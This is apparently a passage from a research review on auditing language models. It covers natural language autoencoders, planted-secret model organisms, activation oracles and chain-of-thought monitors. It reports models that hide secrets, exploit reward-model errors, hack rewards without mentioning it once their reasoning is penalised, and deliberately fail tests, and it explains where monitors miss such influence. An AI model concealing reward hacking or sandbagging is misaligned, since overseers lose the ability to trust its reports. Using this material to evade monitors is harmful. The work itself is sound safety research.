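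The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The swap replaced true details as well as false ones, including quotations that may have contained the correct final token. A tenth of the details could have caused much of the drop. The result also seems to conflict with the audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, where changing one specific claim at a time seldom made a noticeable difference. Both results could be right if the details overlap, because when one changes, the others would still indicate roughly the right activation.

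A cleaner test would keep the quoted final token in each false-start explanation and replace everything else with text from the explanation of another passage that ends in the same token. If the FVE hardly changed, the reconstructor would be relying mainly on the final token. If it fell sharply, the false statements would be carrying information. Researchers could then give the original explanations to a reconstructor trained only on ordinary ones. Success would suggest that the explanations contain shared themes other reconstructors can use, while failure would suggest a convention private to the false-start pair. A simpler control would be to train a reconstructor on the final token alone and see how close its FVE gets to 0.68.

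### Why false text can pass a paraphrase test

A paraphrase test can expose a code in the wording, but a paraphrase keeps any false statements. For example, the false claim that arpilleras began in Portuguese fishing villages might become the claim that the craft comes from fishing communities in Portugal. If the reconstructor uses the idea of Portugal rather than the particular words, it does as well with the paraphrase as with the original, and the false explanation passes the test.

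The test compares two versions of an explanation with each other, but checking whether either is true requires comparing it with the passage. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out any row of the table of subjects above, including the one where each subject has a fixed wrong name.

The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B fits this pattern. Its explanations kept 89% of their reconstruction score after paraphrasing, but a judge in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that about 75% of the claims in randomly sampled explanations were false. Picking the most truthful of five explanations for each activation lowered that only to 69%, so the alternatives were mostly false too.

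### How far the result extends

The experiment used one small, fairly old model, little data and one automated judge. The difference in final FVE between the true and false starts may not mean anything, because it was smaller than the change when one of the researchers later repeated the ordinary run and got about 0.67 instead of 0.70.

That repeat was part of a follow-up to a reader's question about what would happen if training started from the end of the text instead of a description of it. The researcher trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens. A reconstructor that received the exact tokens reached an FVE of 0.81, but the verbalizer was bad at recovering them, and the round trip began at 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, the same as the ordinary run. The verbalizer's explanations then read like loose imitations of the passage. Its explanation of a text about a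 television network and a dishonest web developer got the gist right but the details wrong. The researcher called this a quick experiment and wasn't very confident in it, but it adds a third starting point from which training reached about the same score.

Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than the small one, even about details, though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. So the 7.6% figure shouldn't be applied to it. But its accuracy hardly changed during reinforcement learning, which suggests that it had most of that accuracy already after imitating Claude's summaries. If so, it may depend as much as the small one does on starting from true explanations. Training it from false ones would show whether it does.

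*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* also tests a reward for accuracy, which scores the share of names, numbers and similar details in an explanation that appear in the original text. Over 800 further steps, that share rose from 12% to 42% while reconstruction barely improved, with FVE going from 0.413 to 0.419. This is the reverse of the false-start result. Language model judges preferred the new explanations to the old ones 84% of the time. But the check only matches exact strings, so a verbalizer could raise its score by naming fewer things or by attaching a real name to a false claim.

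## Auditing models set to find knowledge that was planted in another model

A judge can compare an autoencoder's explanation with the text that a model has read, but nobody has a record of what the model knows. Researchers can instead plant the knowledge themselves, by training a model to use a particular fact while denying that it knows the fact. They then set an auditing model to find the fact. Because they chose it, they can mark the auditing model's answer right or wrong. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

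### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes three families of these models:

| Family | What the model knows | How it uses the knowledge | What the auditing model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word, such as "gold" | Gives hints in a guessing game | Name the word in one guess |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction in its prompt | Obeys the instruction, for example by replying in Polish | Describe the instruction in up to five guesses |
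| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gives advice that suits that gender | Choose between the two |

The Taboo model's training conversations contain hints and guesses but never the secret word, so the model has to work it out. The gender model learns in a similar way, from 500 questions whose best answers depend on the user's gender. The side-constraint model receives a new secret with each prompt, written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. All three models also trained on examples of keeping the secret when asked for it.

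To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that depend on the secret. For instance, they asked the Taboo model to give hints for a word of its choice, and it usually chose the secret one. The trained models did about as well on these tasks as models that had not been trained on the secret but had it in their prompts. This is better evidence of knowledge than most experiments on real networks produce, because it shows that the secret affects what the model does.

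### What helps an auditing model guess

The auditing model is always smaller than its target, to imitate people auditing systems more capable than themselves. It is told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial, it reads one exchange with the target. Except in the baseline trials, it also reads the output of one extra technique.

Two of the text-only techniques proved especially useful. In prefilling, the target continues a reply that the auditor has begun with words such as "My secret is:". In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own, in case it learned to keep the secret only when replying as an assistant.

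Other techniques use the target's activations. The logit lens turns an activation from a middle layer into a list of the words the model would be most likely to write if its computation ended at that layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set, each with a label describing the text that triggers it.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and persona sampling gave success rates above 90% for the side-constraint and gender models. These rates are not directly comparable. Guessing the gender at random succeeds half the time, so 90% is four-fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score. For the encoded instructions, the score is a language model's rating of the best of five guesses. Almost no method worked when the auditor directly questioned the Taboo model, whose training had strongly suppressed the English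 word. Asking it to reveal the word in another language helped noticeably.

The activation-based techniques did best on ordinary conversations. A Taboo model has to draw on its secret word to give hints, but it can refuse a direct question without doing so, and then the activations may not contain the word. This matches the argument about the SmartVault, where the predictor has to represent the tampering because its forecast depends on it. An auditor with access to activations should therefore give the target work that requires the secret rather than ask for the secret.

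The researchers also extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before they had learned any secrets. This didn't help the auditor, except in the side-constraint setting, where it gave a weak signal because the original model could already decode some Base64. So the improvement came from the secrets and not just from giving the auditor more to read.

### A model that exploits errors in its reward model

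In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted something closer to a hidden motive, which is much more complex than a secret word. Their model aims to get high scores from its reward model, the system that grades its answers during training, by exploiting that system's known errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model of this kind, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. In the first, the model read invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as for recipes with chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit errors in reward models, not just find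 a behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes.

Three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The 2026 audit replaced the people with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the game. The agent could always talk to the target and, depending on the run, could also search the training data, use an SAE or use a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

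| Training data the agent could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| The first stage only, including the invented documents | Did well by searching | No better |
| Everything | Did worse than with the first stage only | Better than without the NLA |

The percentages come from Anthropic's own summary. The SAE gave no reliable benefit in any of these conditions.

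The agent did worse with more data because it treated the later stages of training as the likely source of misbehaviour and spent its time searching there. When it had only the first stage to search, it soon found the Oxford documents by searching for a phrase like "reward model", which made the NLA nearly a distraction.

The row without training data matters most for real audits. An earlier audit succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the target's documents may just be a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. In a real model, that text could be extremely rare, or the motive might not come from any particular text. They trained their NLA only on generic data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in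 a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply, and the NLA's output described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model bias.

The NLA helped the agent connect behaviours to their cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours the agent found. This makes sense if conversation is already a good way to find behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes. The recipe doesn't include the model's reason for adding chocolate, which the NLA could help the agent find.

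### How far the audit supports the autoencoder

A win rate of 12% is low, but an auditor can run the agent many times. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one correct report in ten is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, compared with at most 26% for agents that win 3% of the time. But an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which of the ten reports, if any, were correct. The agent's reports are best used as leads to check, for example by looking for the training documents they mention.

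The researchers also had information that a real auditor might lack. They applied the NLA just before the middle layer, where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned the model's individual biases but not the reward model. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use and might need to train several NLAs.

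Another complication is that the verbalizer began as a copy of the target. The researchers stress that its training data left out the Oxford documents, but its starting weights had already been trained on them. When an explanation names the Oxford study, the verbalizer may have read this in the activation, or it may have recognised a chocolate recipe and supplied the study from its own weights. Either way, the auditor learns that the target's weights contain the knowledge, which is enough to win the game. Only the first would show that the target was using the study when it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two, because any mention of the study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

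### Set questions about an activation

A tool trained only on the original model avoids this problem, because it has never learned the altered model's secret. Activation oracles are trained this way. They are language models that take another model's activations and a question about them, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answer in ordinary language.

The researchers trained the oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) on about a million examples with activations from an unaltered model, then used them on altered versions of that model without further training. If such an oracle names a Taboo model's word more often for that model than for the original, the word must have come from the activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours' worth of computing on a single high-end chip.

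Unlike an NLA, which learns by reconstruction, an oracle has to learn from questions with known answers. In one training example, a hidden prompt tells an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and learns to describe how the assistant engages the user. This is the baseline strategy from the SmartVault example, with the oracle as the reporter.

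*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. A wrong or empty answer therefore doesn't show that the target model lacks the knowledge.

A confident answer can mislead too, because the question gives the oracle something to build a story around. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. Simple changes to the wording of questions also shifted the oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. (The researchers used a minimal training method, which probably made both problems worse.)

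An invented example shows how much a leading question can weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model represents its user as Russian. If it does, an oracle asked about this says "yes" 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the oracle still says "yes" 30% of the time, because the suggestion is plausible. An NLA, which gets no question, mentions Russian in 40% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule:

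- after a "yes" from the oracle, the chance is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.297), or about 3%;
- after an unprompted mention by the NLA, it is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0099), or about 29%.

The oracle would be more useful for ruling the idea out. If the oracle answers "no", the chance that the idea is right falls to about 0.14%, but if the NLA doesn't mention the idea, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. With numbers like these, an auditor might use the NLA to find ideas and the oracle to rule them out.

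Researchers have tried some partial remedies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed and averaging the two results. This removes a preference for whichever option comes last, but both versions still suggest that the model has such a belief. Asking the oracle how sure it is helps very little. Earlier work had found that the confidence a language model states in writing barely predicts whether its answer is right, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports the same problem in its own tests of oracles. It also cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles on safety tasks were too generic to check. Another method samples several answers and keeps only those that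 agree, which should filter out random inventions but not one that the question prompts every time.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared oracles with other auditing tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten predictions and succeeded if any was right.

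An agent that could only chat with the target succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used an extra model to write many different openings for the target to continue, and returned all the results to the agent. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs. The same techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself. Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, the agent never tried it.

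Access to activations helped with some targets and not others, depending on how the researchers had trained them. The researchers planted some behaviours with documents describing them and others with conversations demonstrating them. They also trained every target not to confess, either by having it imitate good refusals or by a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from activation-based tools, in percentage points |
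|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | +0.9 |
| Documents | Penalties | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Penalties | −3.8 |

These are averages over five tools, and individual cases varied widely. For example, one target had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents and had been trained by imitation not to confess it. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but it found it in 15 with a text-only tool.

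Tools could make the agent worse by giving it too much to follow up. Steering the target towards "honesty", for example, often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap". An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when the evidence is in readable text. In one case, summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic, but the agents mistook this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

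### Training a model to confess

An auditor could also change the target so that it answers questions honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared in two examples, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user asked the model whether its answer was right, and the model told the truth. The training data contained no hidden objectives.

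The researchers then gave the model long tasks with an instruction it was told to keep confidential, such as sending a user's location to an outside address while planning a day trip. Afterwards they asked whether it had hidden goals. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to any, while the retrained model almost always did. When there was no secret instruction, the retrained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of secrets admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model. The retrained model still confessed when its instructions included an innocent cover story.

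This is encouraging evidence for the baseline strategy, since honesty about errors that people can check carried over to a very different kind of secret. But the secret was a sentence in the model's prompt, so the model could report it by repeating what it had read, without translating anything from its own concepts. It also reported what its instructions were, whether or not it had carried them out. A motive that a model acquires gradually in training may not be written down anywhere for the model to repeat.

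### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a specific reason to doubt results on planted knowledge. The researchers took altered models and their originals, ran each pair on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (*h*_altered − *h*_original)

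For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference pointed to words like "cake" and "culinary" even when the text was about something else, which suggests that training had affected more than the planted topic. Adding the difference to the model's activations produced text resembling the training documents. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The traces also appeared in Taboo models.

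Planted knowledge leaves traces because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. Ordinary training covers far more subjects, so representing any one of them all the time is less useful. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases it also made the knowledge harder to plant.

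The Taboo experiments had this problem at first. For an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, and activation-based techniques looked unrealistically effective on Taboo. The results given above come from the later version, which used ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data.

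More realistic training can make planted behaviours much harder to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but the success of activation oracles still varied greatly between methods. Quirks were often among the hardest to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data or when a fresh model learned them by imitating an altered one. The experiments used models of only about a billion parameters, but they show that an oracle's score can depend as much on how researchers planted a quirk as on the oracle's quality.

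Planting knowledge in a model can also damage the model, and the damage doesn't always make the knowledge easier to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that one released model, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Across 19 of the small models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the planted quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

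Wang and colleagues then planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer medical questions. Racial bias was more evident in the reasoning and activations of models that kept more of their medical accuracy. Gender bias was less evident in the activations of models that kept more of their ability to chat. So no simple correction turns a success rate on planted secrets into one for natural secrets. All eleven earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

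### Secrets that researchers didn't plant

A better test uses models that already withhold what they know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that their developers trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models usually refuse or give false answers on these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. GPT-5.2 generated the test questions, and the researchers kept 90 that Qwen3 tended to answer inaccurately. To score the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

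Some methods that work on planted secrets also worked here. Prefilling helped, as did dropping the chat format and having the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. General honesty training had the largest effect on the smaller model, raising the share of facts it recovered over ten attempts at each question from 26% to 73%. The training data had no examples about the censored topics, so the model must already have known these facts.

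But user persona sampling, one of the two most effective techniques on planted secrets, made the answers less honest than they were without it. The smaller model usually stopped before revealing anything, and the larger one then wrote a reply that was still censored. An auditor who chose a method by its results on the gender model could easily have chosen this one.

The censored models are closer to the real problem because they learned the facts in ordinary training, but they were still deliberately trained not to reveal them. Some methods seem to work by disrupting the deliberate training, since even examples of ordinary conversation made the models more truthful. A model that never learned to say something, but wasn't trained to conceal it, might respond differently.

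Nobody planted Qwen3-8B's knowledge about the writers of texts or trained the model to hide it, yet the model reported this knowledge better from an NLA's explanations than from the texts themselves. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the same NLAs on such knowledge and on Taboo models, so the results can be compared directly. For most of their training, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing Taboo words even as they became less useful for dating old books. Choosing the version with the best Taboo score would therefore give a version that is worse at revealing something the model learned naturally.

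The best place to look also differed. The NLAs mentioned a Taboo word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. The researchers also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging the activations over many tokens before running the NLA made Taboo words harder to find but made inventions easier to find, as long as the average stayed within the invented passage. The invention results varied a lot between training runs, but they suggest that an auditor who developed a procedure on Taboo models would examine single tokens and miss some evidence of fabrication.

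## A second model reading the first model's written reasoning

Audits take many runs and often need access to activations. Developers can get evidence more easily from the chain of thought, the reasoning that most recent language models write before they answer. It is the most widely used human-readable channel, and leading AI companies already use second models to check it for misbehaviour.

The second model, called a monitor, is usually a language model with a fixed prompt. It receives the task, the first model's reasoning and often its actions, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. People then review the most suspicious cases. In the ELK contest entries, the reporter's reward depended on how well the second model did. Here, ideally, the monitor's output doesn't affect the first model's reward, and the first model writes its reasoning only to solve the task.

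Monitors often look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, shows the reasoning of a model that was supposed to fix a small code repository, and that reasoning revealed that the model was hacking its reward. The researchers write that, until then, the only general strategy against such behaviour was for people to watch for it themselves, which is unlikely to work as models do more complicated things.

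*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions a monitor can try to answer about the outcome (does this code cheat?), the process (did the model think about weapons?) and influence (why did it give this answer?). Influence matters most when the output looks harmless. If a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, the danger lies in its reason for giving wrong answers, not in the answers themselves. That reason is latent knowledge that the answers alone may not reveal.

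### Reasoning that a model needs

An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a result from its last layer can get back to its first layer only through the text it writes. If a calculation has too many consecutive steps for one pass, the text has to carry the intermediate results, as the notes built into a predictor were meant to.

On an easy question, the model may have settled on its answer before it starts writing, so its written reasoning can be a rationalisation. Researchers test for this by making the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer, it didn't need the written reasoning.

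Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures of monitoring came from reasoning that models didn't need, and that necessary reasoning can be monitored. Their own experiments supported this, with perfect or nearly perfect results. Bürger and colleagues think the distinction is too coarse, because a model may need to reason in writing about the task without needing to do so about the fact that the monitor is looking for. They propose four levels, illustrated here with a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that looks for the influence of the patient's age:

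| Level | What the model needs the reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy and the model could diagnose it at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in a single pass afterwards |
| 2 | Handling the monitored fact | Age slightly biases many steps of the reasoning, and the model can't add its effect separately |
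| 3 | A long run of steps mainly about that fact | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies |

They expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 if the sequence of steps is long enough and nobody has trained the model on the content of its reasoning. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the good results of Emmons and colleagues, whose tasks were very likely at this level.

The argument from necessity also depends on how the model is built. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. Passing activations through the same layers repeatedly lets a model do longer calculations before it has to write anything, so fewer tasks would require readable reasoning.

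### Tests with hints

Researchers usually measure influence with the hint test, which has also been applied to natural language autoencoders. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the researchers pick the hinted option at random from those the model didn't choose without the hint. When the model switches to the hinted option, they can check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

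How often a model acknowledges using hints varies greatly between models, and between a model's reasoning and its final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. Two other models, Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, acknowledged them in 97.8% of reasoning texts, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of answers, respectively. For these three models, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a large advantage over one that reads only the answer, but they were the most extreme cases. Every family of models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

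These percentages can mislead because a model may mention the professor only when it checks its finished answer, in which case the hint appears in the text without having influenced anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns against relying on word searches for this reason, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might make a model reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. If that argument convinced the model, the reasoning is accurate as far as it goes, but a monitor still wouldn't learn from it why the model considered C at all.

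Hint tests also provide little evidence about cases where a model must reason to reach its answer. A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, so these tests are usually at level 0.

### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

Bürger and colleagues therefore looked for hard tasks with many possible answers. These included diagnosing thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, choosing among 48 illnesses after an interview, and guessing an Olympic athlete's sport from eight personal details. To test level 1, they kept only cases where the model gave the correct answer less than 1% probability when it had to answer immediately. In these cases, the reasoning can't have been a rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

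They then deleted one fact from the prompt and compared the results. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers with the fact and *p*₀ the share without it. Among the correct answers given with the fact, the share that it must have influenced is at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly in 50% of attempts when it is given the patient's sex and in 40% when it isn't. Then *R* = (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%. The true share of correct answers influenced by the patient's sex may be higher, because sex may also have influenced answers the model could have reached without it. If only 2% of the correct responses use the patient's sex in their reasoning, the monitorability score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, where 1 means the test found no failure.

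The researchers sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each case and condition, and had another language model judge them. A fact counted only if the reasoning used it, because models often copy out every detail about a patient and then ignore most of them. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels 93% to 95% of the time.

In the thyroid task, the small open model Qwen3-8B almost never wrote that the patient's sex had influenced its diagnosis, though sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers. It also almost never acknowledged the influence of an entry called "query on thyroxine", which affected at least 24% of them. The scores for both were close to zero. In the task with 48 illnesses, sex and age also influenced answers much more often than the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

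Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry went through the model's written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. The researchers tested whether the model had instead reasoned about everything else in writing and considered the fact only at the very end. They took reasoning written without the fact, found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact only there. This produced about 7% of the full effect on the answer for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, which puts these failures at level 2 or higher.

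*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might act as a subtle bias that builds up mostly unstated, making each sentence slightly more likely to favor one answer. No sentence would then be false, and a monitor could read them all without detecting the bias. The paper proposes restarting the reasoning many times from different sentences to find where the answers begin to shift. This can reveal an influence that reading can't, but it takes far more computation than running a monitor.

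These results are good evidence against assuming that the reasoning a model needs to reach an answer lists everything that influenced the answer. They don't show that a model could plan a fraud at length without mentioning it. The facts were harmless, the largest model had 31 billion parameters, and a plan to cheat probably needs more consecutive steps than a slight preference does. The method also can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced, and a model that reported being influenced by everything would get a perfect score.

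### Penalising what the model writes

A developer whose monitor finds a shortcut in a model's written reasoning might want to penalise it during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), gives the figures. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

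During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise is also the rise in the number of hacks, the figures work out like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks, with the starting number set at 100 | 100 | 126 |
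| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking-related words, with the start set at 100 | 100 | 39 |

Hacking grew by about a quarter and the number of silent hacks quadrupled, but talk of hacking fell by more than half, so someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had declined. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

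For illustration, suppose a shortcut earns one point, mentioning it loses half a point, and an honest attempt at a hard task usually earns nothing. Hacking openly then scores 0.5 and hacking silently scores 1, so training favours silence. The human simulator has a similar advantage in the SmartVault. Google's run was small, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. But the monitor was losing evidence as hacking became more common.

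Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally trained against written reasoning, so a policy against doing this doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid it.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning misleading even when nobody reads it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack coding tasks. When the researchers added a Kullback–Leibler penalty for drifting from the original model, the same kind that keeps a verbalizer's writing close to its starting style, the model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described actually solving the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would seldom have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged honest descriptions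 of it.

In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn recommends "as little selection pressure on the chain-of-thought as possible". In the reinforcement learning he describes, the reward depends only on what the model does, not on its reasoning. He admits that an earlier stage, in which the model imitates examples, puts some pressure on the reasoning. The drawback is that developers can use a monitor to discover a problem but can't directly reward the model for satisfying the monitor.

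### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Earlier work did train the reasoning itself, but the aim was to produce solutions that people could check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the model's earlier solutions.

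Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, on problems with known answers:

1. The verifier reads correct and incorrect solutions and learns to tell them apart.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role rewards incorrect ones that do.
3. The prover's new solutions join the examples for training the next verifier, and the game repeats.

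In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. If it is 0.8 above, the helpful prover gets 0.8 for a correct solution and −0.8 for an incorrect one. For the sneaky prover, the signs are reversed. Any solution that doesn't beat the average gets −1, so both provers' solutions have to be convincing before correctness affects the reward.

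The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts the solutions. Soundness means no prover of the same type can get an incorrect solution accepted. Real models can only approximate both, but over successive rounds the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Contractors also got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments.

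By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

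Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had trained the wrong text. They suggested letting one model reason however it likes and training another to turn that reasoning into a checkable write-up, partly because pressure on the reasoning might teach a model to hide its intentions. Google's accident supports that worry. Reasoning models now routinely separate their working from their answers, though usually one model writes both. The hint tests show a drawback: GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93% of its reasoning but left them out of its answers.

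A checkable solution also may not be a full disclosure, because a reader can verify the answer without knowing how the model found it. In the thyroid experiment, every answer the researchers counted was correct, so a perfect verifier would have accepted them all without revealing anything about the influence of the patient's sex.

A perfectly sound verifier would be enough to settle whether the diamond is in the SmartVault, because it would reject every argument that the diamond is safe when it's gone. But the game needs problems with known answers, so the sneaky prover could practise only on thefts that people already understand. As in the baseline strategy, it's an open question whether the verifier would also reject such arguments about other thefts.

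### What the monitor knows but doesn't report

A monitor's verdict can omit things the monitor has detected. In July 2026, researchers tested this with three small open models as monitors. The monitors read transcripts of more capable models working on tasks and reported whether each model had hacked its reward, as some had.

The researchers compared each stated verdict with the monitor's written reasoning and with text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) decoded from the monitor's activation at the token where it answered "yes" or "no". A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, predicted from the words in each of these two texts whether the agent had cheated.

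The decoded text was better evidence than the stated verdict on most sets of transcripts, so the monitors had information that their verdicts left out. The monitors' written reasoning was better evidence still and caught more of the hacks that the verdicts missed. A probe trained directly on the activations did best overall. The decoded text caught some hacks that the reasoning missed, though the reverse was more common, so using both might catch more than either alone.

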